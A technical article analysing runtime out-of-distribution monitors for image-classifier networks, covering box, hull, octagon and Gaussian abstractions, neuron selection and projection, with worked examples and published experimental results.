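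Real rates can be lower or higher than these figures. They can be lower because a ReLU neuron whose recorded minimum is zero can only leave its range upwards, which roughly halves its contribution. They can be higher because the network has learned from the training images, so its activations on them may be more regular than on new ones. The CIFAR-10 networks in the 2020 experiments classified 99% of training images correctly but only 71–95% of test images, so the assumption that training and test activations share a single distribution is doubtful there.

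Clustering also raises the rate, because m is then the number of vectors in one box rather than in the whole class. If k-means splits 1,000 vectors into four clusters of 250, the independent-neuron figure for 84 neurons rises from 15.5% to about 49%. The increase is smaller if some new vectors that fall outside one box are inside another box of the same class. This helps explain why Henzinger and colleagues needed coarser clusters and wider boxes for traffic signs.

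Under the limit, each box needs about 200 training vectors per watched neuron to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 1%, or about 102,000 vectors for 512 neurons. A user with less data can widen the intervals, allow a few values to fall outside them, or watch fewer neurons.

### The cost of a tighter shape

Any shape that fits inside the box and still contains all the training vectors rejects everything the box rejects, and usually more. The smallest convex shape that contains them all is the convex hull, which in two dimensions looks like a rubber band stretched around the points. It follows correlations closely, so it excludes the box's empty corners.

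In high dimensions, however, the hull contains almost no new points. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), by Balestriero and colleagues, presents a theorem that, for points drawn uniformly from a ball, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of the old ones goes to zero as the dimension grows, unless the number of points grows exponentially. In experiments on standard datasets, the probability also fell exponentially with the number of dimensions considered. According to *On the expected number of facets for the convex hull of samples* (2024), a Gaussian distribution requires even more points, with the number growing faster than c^d for any constant c, where d is the dimension.

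A monitor built on the hull of a wide layer would therefore warn about nearly every ordinary input. The box needs a number of training vectors proportional to d, so it is usable partly because it is loose. Practical alternatives have to remove some of the empty space without needing too many more training vectors.

### Octagons and balls

An octagon limits each neuron's activation, as a box does, and also limits the sum and difference of every pair of activations. In two dimensions, these extra limits cut off the box's corners diagonally, leaving a shape with up to eight sides.

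For class A in the worked example, the sum of the two activations ranges from 0.75 to 1.00, and the first minus the second ranges from −0.15 to 0.04. The vector (0.31, 0.50), which lies in an empty corner of the box, has a difference of −0.19, so the octagon rejects it. But the octagon also rejects (0.50, 0.51), which the box accepts, because its sum is 1.01. The coordinates of that vector differ from those of a training vector by only 0.02 and 0.03.

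An octagon over d neurons has one interval for each neuron and two for each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs, so it has d² intervals and stores 2d² numbers. That is 3,200 numbers for 40 neurons and 14,112 for 84, compared with 80 and 168 for a box. The time to check an input also grows with d². By the counting argument, the upper limit on the false alarm rate rises from 2d/(m + 1) to 2d²/(m + 1), or from 1.3% to 53% for 40 neurons and m = 6,000 vectors. The true increase should be much smaller, because the same vectors tend to set many of the extremes.

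The diagonals' fixed slope is a further weakness. If one neuron ranges up to 10 and another up to 0.1, their sum and difference depend mostly on the first neuron and reveal little about how the two vary together. Rescaling the neurons first would help.

A ball, by contrast, captures too little detail. Its radius is the same in every direction, but neurons have very different ranges, and Henzinger and colleagues found balls too coarse to be effective. In the worked example, the smallest ball around class A's vectors has a radius of 0.111, set almost entirely by the first neuron, and covers nearly three times the area of the box.

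They compared the three shapes on the second-to-last layer of the MNIST network, and also tested boxes on four layers. The four-layer boxes detected more out-of-distribution inputs than the octagons, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds instead of 121. This suggests that using more layers was a better use of computing time than adding pairwise limits to one layer. It doesn't show that boxes are the better shape, because the octagons were tested on only one layer.

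Other methods deal with correlation more directly. One rotates the box to align with the directions in which the data vary most. Another, as Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan explain, uses the Mahalanobis distance, which rescales distances by the correlations in the data. Yahiaoui and colleagues object that its usual form assumes the classes are roughly Gaussian and have similar correlations, which may not be true of a network's activations.

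### Resolution boxes

Clustering tightens an abstraction while keeping the shape simple, but the 2020 monitor had no measure of how much empty space remained in its boxes. Wu and colleagues added such a measure, which they call clustering coverage:

1. Draw a global box around all the vectors, and a local box around each cluster.
2. Divide each side of the global box into as many equal pieces as there are vectors, ignoring sides of zero length. This divides the box into cells.
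3. Calculate the share of cells that the local boxes touch.

In their example, one cluster contains the vectors (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and the other contains (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). The global box is [0.1, 1.0] × [0.2, 1.0], which is divided into a 5 × 5 grid because there are five vectors. The first cluster's box touches 4 cells and the second's touches 3, so the coverage is 7/25, or 28%, and clustering removes most of the global box.

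The local boxes fill only 12.5% of the global box's area, so the cells make them look larger than they are. Plain volume has a worse flaw, because a local box with zero width in even one dimension has zero volume.

Counting each cell only once takes a lot of computation when many boxes overlap. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate an upper bound on the count by adding up the cells of all local boxes, and a lower bound by subtracting the overlaps between pairs of boxes from that sum. On the MNIST output layer, the bounds differed by less than 0.1%. Coverage hardly changed when τ was near 0 or 1, so they use repeated halving to find the range in between where it does change, and look for the best τ there.

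The published coverage curves all come from output layers with ten neurons. Coverage would be less useful in wide layers, where almost any clustering would appear tight. A local box that spans 80% of every side of the global box fills about 11% of its volume in ten dimensions, but less than a hundred-millionth in 84 dimensions.

Wu and colleagues also use the network's mistakes. For each class, they build one set of boxes from inputs that the network correctly assigned to that class and another from inputs that the network wrongly assigned to it. The monitor then has three possible outputs.

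| In a box of correct predictions | In a box of wrong predictions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | accept |
| yes | yes | uncertain |
| no | yes or no | reject |

In their small example network, the correct vectors for one class form two groups, and the mistakes lie in the gap between them. A single box around both groups would contain all the mistakes, so the monitor would be uncertain about any vector in that region. With a separate box for each group, the monitor rejects the mistakes. It also rejects a new vector from another part of the gap, (0.58, 0.56), that it would have accepted outright with the single box.

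If many verdicts are uncertain, either the boxes are too coarse or the network itself mixes right and wrong cases. Lowering τ helps to tell these causes apart, because finer clusters remove the overlap that comes from coarse boxes. Wu and colleagues point out that this test has a limit, because clusters of a single vector remove practically all overlap but make the boxes pointless.

Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors for the MNIST network, one for each combination of ten classes, four layers and twelve values of τ. For most classes, the output-layer monitors gave no uncertain verdicts, or none once τ was small, and they concluded that the network separates its classes well. The evidence for this is thin because the network misclassified only 0.24% of its 60,000 training images, or about 14 per class. If the ten output neurons were independent, a further mistake of the same kind would fall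 outside a box around 14 such mistakes about 76% of the time. Uncertain verdicts would then be rare even if correctly and incorrectly classified images were mixed together in the output layer.

### Searching the empty corners

Another approach is to keep the box and look for the parts of it that most need testing. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, define a corner as a region where every neuron is within a small distance δ of its minimum or maximum. A corner is supported if it contains a training vector and unsupported otherwise. Listing trillions of corners is impractical, so they encode positions in the box as bit strings and work with whole sets of strings.

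Each neuron gets φ bits. A value within δ of the minimum becomes φ zeros, and a value within δ of the maximum becomes φ ones. The range in between splits into φ − 1 equal parts, and each part's code has one more 1 at the end than the code below it. With φ = 3, the codes from low to high are 000, 001, 011 and 111. The Hamming distance between two codes, which is the number of bits where they differ, is therefore the number of steps between the two values.

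The encoding gives these codes for class A in the worked example, with δ set to 0.02 for the first neuron and 0.01 for the second.

| Training vector | Code |
|---|---|
| (0.30, 0.45) | 000 000 |
| (0.38, 0.51) | 001 111 |
| (0.40, 0.48) | 001 011 |
| (0.52, 0.48) | 111 011 |

The four corners are 000 000, 000 111, 111 000 and 111 111, and only the first is supported. The corners 000 111 and 111 111 each differ from a training code in a single bit. The corner 111 000, where the first neuron is high and the second low, is at least two bits from every training code, so a search that discards corners within one bit of the data would select it for testing.

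For a real layer, the algorithm stores the training codes in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph that represents a set of bit strings. It subtracts these codes from the set of all corners, which leaves the unsupported ones. It then removes any corner within a chosen distance of a training code. If the monitor has several boxes, the algorithm also removes any corner that lies well inside another box.

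Cheng, Wu and colleagues tested the method on the last hidden layers of an MNIST network (40 neurons) and a traffic-sign network (84 neurons). For each network, they selected 1,000 unsupported corners and sampled ten points from every corner. They fed the MNIST points into the rest of the network, and many received a high softmax confidence, even in corners more than three bits from any training vector. The network could therefore produce a wrong answer with high confidence in a region where the monitor would not raise a warning.

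To fix this, they retrain only the layers after the watched one. They add the sampled points to the training data, with equal probability for every class as the target output. The earlier layers stay the same, so the boxes remain valid. After retraining, the average confidence at these points was 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes. Accuracy fell slightly on the training images, from 99.34% to 99.24%, and barely changed on the test images, from 98.8% to 98.84%.

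The 1,000 corners are about one in a billion of those in the 40-neuron box. The experiment didn't measure whether the retrained network detects more unfamiliar images, or show how often real inputs reach such corners. Cheng, Wu and colleagues first tried to compose suitable images by finding which part of a picture drives each neuron to its extremes. This failed because the parts overlapped. For a 20 km/h sign, much the same area produced a neuron's highest and lowest values.

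Gradually changing an existing image to move its activation vector towards a chosen corner and its prediction towards a wrong class worked better. One altered picture of a 1 landed in the target corner, and the network classified it as a 4. When δ was small, a particular corner was often hard to reach, though this doesn't prove that no image lands there. Deliberate changes can therefore exploit the empty space in a box, but the experiments don't show that ordinary novel inputs end up there.

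## A two-neuron example of what projection loses

Henzinger and colleagues watch every neuron in a layer, although they note that usually only some of them matter for a given class. Watching fewer values saves memory and lowers the limit on the false-alarm rate. To do this, a monitor can drop neurons, or it can project the activation vector onto a few new axes, each a weighted sum of neurons, and fit a box to the projected values. With two neurons, we can easily check by hand which warnings each method loses or adds.

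### Four training vectors, four monitors

Suppose a class has four training inputs, with activation vectors (2, 1), (1, 2), (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). Each neuron's activation ranges from −2 to 2, so the box is [−2, 2] × [−2, 2]. ReLU neurons could not produce the negative values, but shifting every vector by the same amount would not change the results.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that has the most remaining variance, and so on. Here each neuron has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance is 2, so the correlation is 0.8. The first principal component is (a₁ + a₂)/√2, where a₁ and a₂ are the two activations. Its variance is 4.5, or 90% of the total. The second is (a₁ − a₂)/√2, with a variance of 0.5. In every training vector, a₁ + a₂ is 3 or −3 and a₁ − a₂ is 1 or −1, so a box fitted to the components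 requires |a₁ + a₂| ≤ 3 and |a₁ − a₂| ≤ 1.

The table compares the original box with three alternatives on four new vectors.

| New vector | Both neurons | Neuron 1 only | Sum only | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 5) | warns | accepts | warns | warns |
| (3, −3) | warns | warns | accepts | warns |
| (2, 2) | accepts | accepts | warns | warns |
| (1, −1) | accepts | accepts | accepts | warns |

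Dropping neuron 2 loses the warning about (0, 5), because only the second value is out of range. Keeping only the sum loses the warning about (3, −3), because both values are out of range but their sum, 0, is not. The sum also adds a warning about (2, 2), because both values are within their ranges but their sum, 4, is above 3, the largest sum in the training data.

Keeping both components discards nothing and only rotates the box, but the rotation also changes the detector's decisions. The rotated box excludes (1, −1), where the two activations differ by 2.

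These extra warnings are useful only if the inputs are unfamiliar. The vector (2, 2) is a distance of 1 from two training vectors, so an ordinary input could easily produce it. The vector (1, −1) is more suspicious, because the two neurons otherwise rise and fall together.

### Dropping neurons can only remove warnings

Let S be the set of watched neurons and T a smaller set of neurons taken from S. For each cluster C of training vectors, let lᵢ(C) and uᵢ(C) be the smallest and largest values of neuron i. The monitor on S accepts a vector v if some cluster C of the predicted class satisfies

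lᵢ(C) ≤ vᵢ ≤ uᵢ(C) for every neuron i in S.

The same cluster then satisfies the condition for every neuron in T, because every neuron in T is also in S. Each neuron has its own minimum and maximum, so its limits are the same in both monitors. The predicted class is also the same, because the network still uses all its neurons. The monitor on T therefore accepts everything that the monitor on S accepts.

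If the clusters and thresholds are fixed, dropping neurons therefore cannot raise the true positive rate or the false-alarm rate on any test set, no matter which neurons are kept. Dropping them is worthwhile only if it removes enough false alarms, or saves enough computation, to make up for the lost detections.

Dropping a neuron is equivalent to extending its interval to the whole number line. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes the same effect in the Boolean monitor that preceded boxes, where unwatched neurons may take any value. That monitor can also allow up to a fixed number of differences from a known pattern of active and inactive neurons. The proof still applies, because dropping a neuron cannot create a new difference.

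The result also extends to some graded scores. Yahiaoui and colleagues score an input by the number of values outside their intervals or by the distance to the box. Dropping a neuron cannot increase either score, so it cannot add a warning at a fixed threshold. But the result fails for a score that divides by the number of watched neurons. For (0, 5), one of the two neurons is out of range, a share of 50%, but if the monitor watches only neuron 2, the share rises to 100%.

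AUROC has no such guarantee, even when the score is a simple count of out-of-range values. Suppose (0, 5) comes from an unfamiliar input and (2.1, 1) from an ordinary one. With both neurons, each vector has one value out of range, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 50%. Watching only neuron 2 raises it to 100%, and watching only neuron 1 lowers it to 0%. Neither vector's count increases, but their ranking changes.

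### New clusters and new thresholds

Engineers who drop neurons often rebuild the whole monitor, a case the proof doesn't cover. K-means groups vectors by their distance across all watched neurons, so dropping one neuron can change the groups.

Suppose the training data also include (1, −2), and the monitor uses two clusters. With both neurons, k-means groups the new vector with (−2, −1) and (−1, −2). The resulting box, [−2, 1] × [−2, −1], contains (0, −1.5), so the monitor accepts that vector. With neuron 1 alone, k-means groups the new vector with (2, 1) and (1, 2), because its first value is 1. The intervals are then [−2, −1] and [1, 2], and the monitor warns about (0, −1.5). If the monitor kept the clusters found with both neurons, one interval would run from −2 to 1, and it would still accept (0, −1.5).

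A new threshold can have the same effect. If dropping neurons reduces false alarms, a user who wants the monitor to accept 95% of familiar inputs can tighten the threshold until acceptance falls back to 95%, and the tighter monitor may detect more unfamiliar inputs.

For example, suppose a user widens the original box just enough to accept a familiar vector, (1, 3). Widening both intervals by the same factor gives [−3, 3] × [−3, 3], which also accepts an unfamiliar vector, (2.5, 0). A monitor that checks only neuron 1 accepts (1, 3) without any widening and warns about (2.5, 0). Dropping neuron 2 improves detection here because only that neuron's value required a wider box. A smaller monitor can therefore do better in tests that hold the false-alarm rate constant, without contradicting the proof.

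### What a linear projection discards

A linear projection multiplies the activation vector v by a matrix P with fewer rows than columns. There are then always directions w, other than zero, for which Pw = 0. These directions make up the discarded subspace, and for any such w,

P(v + w) = Pv + Pw = Pv.

A detector that uses only the projected values therefore gives v and v + w the same score, however large w is. In the example, the sum discards the direction (1, −1). The training vector (2, 1) and the vector (102, −99) both sum to 3, so no clustering, threshold or tighter shape applied after the projection can distinguish them. A box monitor could still warn if such a large change altered the network's prediction, because the monitor would then check the boxes of a different class.

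Keeping the low-variance directions instead only changes which anomalies the detector misses. *Network Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2014) describes a detector for computer networks that ignores the main components and warns when the remaining part of the vector is longer than a limit δ. Consider an anomaly that shifts a familiar vector by a distance f in some direction, and let r be the share of this distance that remains after removing the main components. The detector is certain to warn if

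f > 2δ / r.

In the two-neuron example, this detector would watch only the difference, with δ = 1/√2. A change in neuron 1 alone has r = 1/√2, so the change must be larger than 2 to guarantee a warning. For example, if neuron 1 rises from its value in the vector (1, 2), the difference must go from −1 to above 1 to leave the permitted range. If both neurons rise equally, r is zero, and the detector misses the change regardless of its size.

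A box fitted after a projection is in general neither stricter nor looser than the original box. The sum-only monitor accepts (3, −3), which the original rejects, and rejects (2, 2), which the original accepts. If a projection discards a direction, its monitor accepts some vectors outside the original box, because moving a training vector far enough in that direction takes it out of the box without changing its projection.

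The projected box also rejects some vectors that the original box accepts, unless the neurons reach their extremes in the same training vectors. The largest sum in the training data is 3, while the neurons' separate maxima add up to 4. These would be equal only if a single training vector had both neurons at their maximum. With many neurons, a single vector rarely holds every extreme that an axis combines, so a projected box will usually be stricter than the original for some vectors. A monitor that only drops neurons never rejects a vector that the original accepts, because each remaining axis contains a single neuron.

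Rotating without dropping any components discards no subspace, but the resulting box can still be stricter than the original in some places and looser in others. Here, the rotated box happens to lie entirely inside the original, with an area of 6 instead of 16. If (2, 2) is added to the training data, the original box and the principal directions stay the same, but the rotated box now extends to points whose coordinates sum to 4. It then accepts (2.5, 1.5), which lies outside the original box, and still rejects (1, −1), which lies inside it.

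Amato, Parton and Scozzari, in *Deriving numerical abstract domains via Principal Component Analysis*, use rotated boxes to analyse computer programs. In one example, the recorded values of two variables lie close to a falling diagonal line, and rotating the box reduces its area from 25 to 5. They warn that a poor choice of axes makes the fit worse. An ordinary box fits points along the horizontal axis perfectly, but if the points extend without limit in both directions, a box rotated by 45 degrees around them covers the whole plane. PCA wouldn't produce that angle for those points, but its axes depend on the sample. Removing one of the eleven points in the diagonal example turned the axes by about two degrees.

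### Variance kept and detection kept

People who use PCA often choose the number of components by the share of variance they keep, but a high share does not guarantee that the monitor keeps most of its ability to detect unfamiliar inputs. In the example, the sum keeps 90% of the variance, and a monitor on the sum misses (3, −3). A monitor on the difference alone, which keeps only 10%, would warn about both (0, 5) and (3, −3), the two vectors that the original box rejects. It would miss (4, 4), which the monitor on the sum catches.

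Variance is computed from the training data, so it measures how much familiar inputs differ from each other. Detection depends on how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, and the training data don't show in which direction an unfamiliar input will deviate. Similarly, Chang (1983) proved in *On Using Principal Components before Separating a Mixture* that when data mix two normally distributed groups, the principal components with the most variance do not necessarily separate the groups best.

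One advantage of low-variance directions is that familiar values cover a narrow range, so smaller deviations stand out. In the example, a vector starting at the centre has to move 2.12 along the first component to leave the permitted range, but only 0.71 along the second.

Tveten (2019), in *Which principal components are most sensitive to distributional changes?*, studied this for two correlated, normally distributed variables, each scaled to a variance of 1. Their components are again the sum and the difference, and a correlation of 0.8 gives the same 90% and 10% split. Tveten measures sensitivity by the Hellinger distance H between a component's distributions before and after a change. This distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. If the mean moves by m along a component with variance λ, then

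H² = 1 − exp(−m² / 8λ).

At a correlation of 0.8, the variances are 1.8 for the sum and 0.2 for the difference, which gives these distances.

| Change in the two means | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| One rises by 1 | 0.18 | 0.52 |
| Both rise by 1 | 0.36 | 0 |
| One rises by 1, the other falls by 1 | 0 | 0.84 |

If both means rise by different amounts, the difference is more sensitive only when one rise is more than twice the other. Tveten's general condition gives a ratio of about 4.8 instead, but it contains a slip in the algebra that doesn't affect the cases in the table.

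In simulations with 20 and 100 variables, Tveten found that the low-variance components were more sensitive on average, but results varied widely with the correlations and the kind of change. *Online Detection of Sparse Changes in High-Dimensional Data Streams Using Tailored Projections* (2019) builds on this by choosing components according to the change the user wants to detect. Choosing them this way is harder in OOD detection, because the user seldom knows what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

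Results on real networks are also mixed. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) got better detection from low-variance components. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) suggests that some colour changes mainly affect high-variance components.

### Projections in plots

Using a projection only for a plot does not reduce detections, because the monitor still decides with the full vector. Henzinger and colleagues include such a plot for an MNIST network trained on two digits and given a third. It shows the test vectors and the three boxes for each class in two arbitrarily chosen dimensions of the second-to-last layer.

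If each plotted dimension is a single neuron, a point outside every box in the plot is also outside every full box, by the same proof as for dropping neurons. Most of the unfamiliar digits are outside every box in the plot, so the monitor rejects them whichever class the network predicts. Three unfamiliar digits appear inside a box of one class, but they may be outside the full box in a dimension that the plot leaves out, just as (0, 5) looks normal on a plot of neuron 1.

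A plot of principal components is easier to misread. In the example, the training vectors have sums from −3 to 3, but vectors inside the original box can have sums from −4 to 4. A reader who assumed that the box ends where the training points do would wrongly conclude that the monitor rejects (2, 2), which has a sum of 4. A reader can be sure from the sum alone that a vector is outside the box only if the sum is below −4 or above 4.

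Points that overlap in a plot may also be far apart in the full layer. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuing Feature Separation Based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a CIFAR-10 network to move the activations of unfamiliar images into dimensions that familiar images hardly use. They then plotted the activations in two dimensions, using the output weights of two classes as directions, and again with a third axis. A vector at right angles to both class directions lands at the origin of the two-dimensional plot, however long it is, and only the third axis can show how far from the origin it is. They calculated that axis from the unfamiliar images, which is reasonable for an illustration, but a monitor built only from familiar data could not do this.

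## Watching fewer neurons: three experiments

If the clusters and thresholds stay fixed, dropping neurons can remove warnings but can't add any. The proof doesn't show how many detections a real network would lose. Three experiments on image classifiers tested ways to keep the useful neurons and ignore the rest. Two of them ranked neurons by their influence on the class score, and the third dropped neurons whose values were spread too evenly.

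### Patterns of active and inactive neurons

Cheng and colleagues published the earliest of these experiments in 2018, using the Boolean monitor that preceded boxes. For each class, the monitor stores the activation patterns of all training images that the network classified correctly, with one bit per neuron recording whether it was active. It compares a new input only with the patterns of the predicted class.

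The monitor keeps the patterns in a binary decision diagram. Each node stands for one neuron and has branches for 0 and 1, so checking a pattern means following a single path, with at most one step per watched neuron. Memory is the harder constraint, and Cheng and colleagues put the practical limit at around 200 neurons.

A monitor that accepts only exact matches rejects many ordinary inputs, so the user can allow up to γ bits to differ from a stored pattern. To enlarge the pattern 001 by one bit, the algorithm ignores each neuron in turn, which adds 101, 011 and 000. Repeating this γ times adds every pattern within Hamming distance γ. Cheng and colleagues raise γ step by step on labelled validation images, looking for a value at which the prediction is likely to be wrong when the monitor gives a warning.

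### Choosing neurons by gradient

To stay within the memory limit, Cheng and colleagues watch only the neurons that most influence the score of the class in question. They measure influence by the gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the neuron's activation changes, and keep the neurons with the largest absolute gradients. The score is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the gradient for a neuron in that layer is its weight.

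Watching fewer neurons can make a monitor accept a vector that the full box rejects. In the small network used earlier to illustrate the box monitor, the score for class A is 1.1h₁ + 0.2h₂, so a monitor limited to one neuron would keep the first. The full box for A rejects the vector (0.45, 0.30) only because of its second value, so the smaller monitor would accept it.

Choosing neurons by their influence on the score makes sense for finding wrong predictions, since a neuron with no influence on any class can't have caused one. It is less suited to finding novelties, which may push a neuron far out of range whether or not the score depends on it. The gradient also doesn't measure how much a neuron's activation varies. A neuron with weight 0.1 and activations between 0 and 10 can change the score by up to 1, yet it ranks below a neuron with weight 0.5 and activations between 0 and 0.1, which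 can change the score by at most 0.05.

### Results on digits and traffic signs

Cheng and colleagues tested one network on MNIST digits and another on GTSRB traffic signs. They watched all 40 neurons in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network. For the traffic-sign network, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched 21 of the 84 neurons (25%) in the last hidden layer. The MNIST network misclassified 1.19% of the validation images and the traffic-sign network 3.27%.

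| Monitor | γ | Images with an unseen pattern | Share of these that were misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 40 neurons | 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% |
| | 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% |
| | 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% |
| Stop sign, 21 neurons | 0 | 32.92% | 10.13% |
| | 1 | 15.00% | 19.44% |
| | 2 | 7.08% | 41.17% |
| | 3 | 4.58% | 54.54% |

With exact matching (γ = 0), the stop-sign monitor issued warnings for about a third of the images, ten times the network's error rate. Cheng and colleagues concluded that this setting was too strict for the network and highlighted the results at γ = 3, where more than half of the warnings were correct.

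The percentages in the last column rise with γ for both networks, but the monitors catch fewer mistakes. The stop-sign figures are consistent with a test on 240 images in which the monitor gave 79 warnings at γ = 0, 8 of them correct, and 11 warnings at γ = 3, 6 of them correct. By those counts, raising γ removed 66 of the 71 false alarms and lost only two correct warnings. On MNIST, with 10,000 images, the number of correct warnings fell from 82 to 19, out of 119 mistakes. The MNIST monitor with γ = 2, which Cheng and colleagues describe as largely silent, missed 84% of the network's errors.

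The stop-sign result is encouraging, but six correct warnings out of 11 is a tiny sample. The experiment also didn't include a monitor on all 84 neurons, so it doesn't show what monitoring the other 63 would have caught.

Comparing the two monitors at the same γ wouldn't settle the question either, because the same γ is more permissive when there are fewer neurons. With 21 neurons, 1,562 of the roughly 2.1 million possible patterns lie within three bits of any given pattern, or about one in 1,300. With 84 neurons, 98,855 patterns lie within three bits, out of about 2 × 10²⁵. Anyone who changes the number of watched neurons therefore has to choose γ again.

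### Later Boolean monitors

One bit records very little about a neuron's value, so one extension uses two bits to divide the values into four ranges. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues note that the Hamming distance then loses its physical meaning. With ordinary binary numbering, for instance, the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

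The tutorial also describes choosing neurons by their consistency instead of their influence. For each class, the monitor keeps only neurons whose pre-activations are always positive or always negative, and warns when too many of them cross a recorded bound. This excludes neurons that switch on and off among familiar inputs, because those neurons are likely to produce unseen patterns and false alarms.

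Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of out-of-distribution samples using binary neuron activation patterns*, judged that the 2018 method could not scale to modern networks. They dropped the decision diagram, stored every training pattern in an array, and used a graphics processor to compare a new pattern with all of them at once. The smallest Hamming distance is a graded score, so the user can adjust the threshold without rebuilding anything. But they chose the layers and other settings by detection accuracy on a validation set that includes OOD images, which a user may not have. A 2026 box method by Yahiaoui and colleagues also uses on/off patterns, but to form clusters.

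### Gaussian intervals and voting

In 2024, Hashemi and colleagues applied gradient selection to a monitor that uses the size of each activation. The monitor combines the clusters of the 2020 box monitor with the intervals of their earlier Gaussian monitor. Within each cluster, every neuron gets an interval extending two standard deviations on either side of its mean, which would contain about 95% of the recorded values if they were normally distributed. Unlike the side of a box, this interval barely changes when the training set includes a single unusual image.

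The monitor compares the new vector with the closest clusters and warns if too few values are inside a cluster's intervals. It doesn't require every value to be inside, because that would reject almost all familiar inputs. If 64 independent neurons are each inside their intervals 95% of the time, all of them are inside for only 0.95⁶⁴, or 3.8%, of familiar inputs. Hashemi and colleagues set the required number on separate images, to reach their usual target of accepting 90% of correctly classified inputs.

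The 2023 tutorial criticises monitors that assume a normal distribution without checking, and recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution. The inequality guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. This objection matters less for a monitor that sets its threshold on separate images, because the required number of votes falls if the intervals contain fewer values than expected.

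Gradients can differ from one input to the next, and the 2018 paper doesn't explain how to rank neurons when they do. Hashemi and colleagues add up each neuron's absolute gradient over many known inputs of a class. But in their main experiment, the watched layer feeds directly into a linear output layer. Each neuron's gradient is therefore its weight, which is the same for every input, and the neurons are ranked by the size of their weights, as in the 2018 paper.

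### Detection with a quarter of the neurons

The experiment used three clusters per class and a CIFAR-10 network with 64 neurons in its last hidden layer. The monitor used pre-activations, which worked better than activations on this network. The table gives the true positive rates.

| Inputs the network got wrong | 100% of neurons | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 images | 21.71% | 17.74% | 20.05% | 19.59% |
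| Traffic signs | 39% | 44% | 41% | 36% |
| Textures | 15% | 13% | 21% | 21% |
| CIFAR-100 objects | 20% | 17% | 18% | 12% |
| Gaussian noise | 19.49% | 13.62% | 16.43% | 18.34% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 26.20% | 12.44% | 17.35% | 22.89% |
| Changed contrast | 32.42% | 28.82% | 31.32% | 29.58% |
| Blur | 17.02% | 9.21% | 11.25% | 12.05% |
| Inverted colours | 21.76% | 14.14% | 16.86% | 18.73% |
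| Rotation | 20.74% | 13.32% | 17.11% | 20.27% |
| Changed brightness | 24.58% | 22.05% | 24.36% | 21.99% |

Monitoring all 64 neurons gave the best rate in nine of the eleven rows, but the rates don't fall steadily as neurons are removed. In eight rows the rate is lowest at 75% and partly recovers with even fewer neurons.

This is consistent with the proof because Hashemi and colleagues reset the threshold for each number of neurons. As in the two-neuron example, dropping neurons that mostly cause false alarms can allow a stricter threshold.

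The monitor can only allow a whole number of neurons to be outside their intervals, so its acceptance rate also changes in steps. Suppose again that the neurons are independent and each is inside its interval 95% of the time. With 64 neurons, allowing five outside accepts almost exactly 90% of familiar inputs. With 16, allowing one outside accepts 81% and allowing two accepts 96%. A 16-neuron monitor that has to accept at least 90% must therefore allow two. It would raise false alarms on only 4% of familiar inputs, and it would detect fewer unfamiliar ones for that reason alone. Real neurons are correlated, so the actual steps will differ, but they get larger as the number of neurons falls.

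Hashemi and colleagues conclude that watching a quarter of the neurons doesn't drastically reduce performance. That is fair for most rows, but random warnings at the same false-alarm rate would catch 10% of the errors. On ordinary images, the full monitor beats that baseline by 11.7 percentage points, and the monitor on 25% of the neurons beats it by 9.6. On CIFAR-100 objects, the margin shrinks from 10 points to 2. On blurred images, the monitor on 75% of the neurons did slightly worse than chance.

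Choosing the neurons with a second network made little difference. Hashemi and colleagues trained small networks to predict from the pre-activations whether the classifier was right, and ranked neurons by their influence on that prediction. With 75% of the neurons, this ranking gave higher rates than the original one on six of the eleven test sets and lower rates on five.

Clustering mattered much more than the number of neurons. Without clusters, the monitor on all 64 neurons caught only 5.20% of the errors on ordinary images, about half the chance rate. Misclassified images therefore scored as more typical than correctly classified ones. A different monitor, which accounts for correlations by fitting one multivariate Gaussian per class, caught 24.21% without clusters. Splitting its data into three clusters reduced this to 16.20%, perhaps because each cluster had fewer vectors for estimating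 2,080 variances and covariances.

### The Monitizer test framework

Hashemi and colleagues ran these tests in *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a framework for tuning and comparing monitors. It includes 19 monitors, 9 datasets and 15 networks. Some of its OOD images are familiar ones distorted by noise, blur or rotation, and others come from different datasets. The user specifies which kind of OOD input matters most and what share of familiar inputs the monitor must accept, and the program searches for suitable settings. It then reports the results for each kind of input separately, because a monitor that does well on one often does badly on another.

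Some of the test sets are small. According to Monitizer's *Benchmarks* page, the developers selected by hand the traffic signs and CIFAR-100 objects used with CIFAR-10, and the whole-number rates in the table suggest about 100 images in each set. For a measured rate p on n images, Azeem and colleagues give the 95% confidence interval as

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 100 images, a rate of 15% has a margin of about 7 points either way. The improvement on textures, from 15% to 21%, could easily be chance. Even the fall on CIFAR-100 objects, from 20% to 12%, isn't conclusive. Rates with decimals must come from more than 100 images, so the smaller losses in those rates are more trustworthy.

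Azeem and colleagues also compared the original box monitor with the unclustered Gaussian monitor on MNIST. They tuned both to detect CIFAR-10 photographs while accepting at least 70% of digits. The Gaussian monitor detected 99% of the photographs, while the box monitor detected none, which is far below chance. But the Gaussian monitor also rejected 29% of the digits, compared with 9% for the boxes, so the two detection rates aren't directly comparable.

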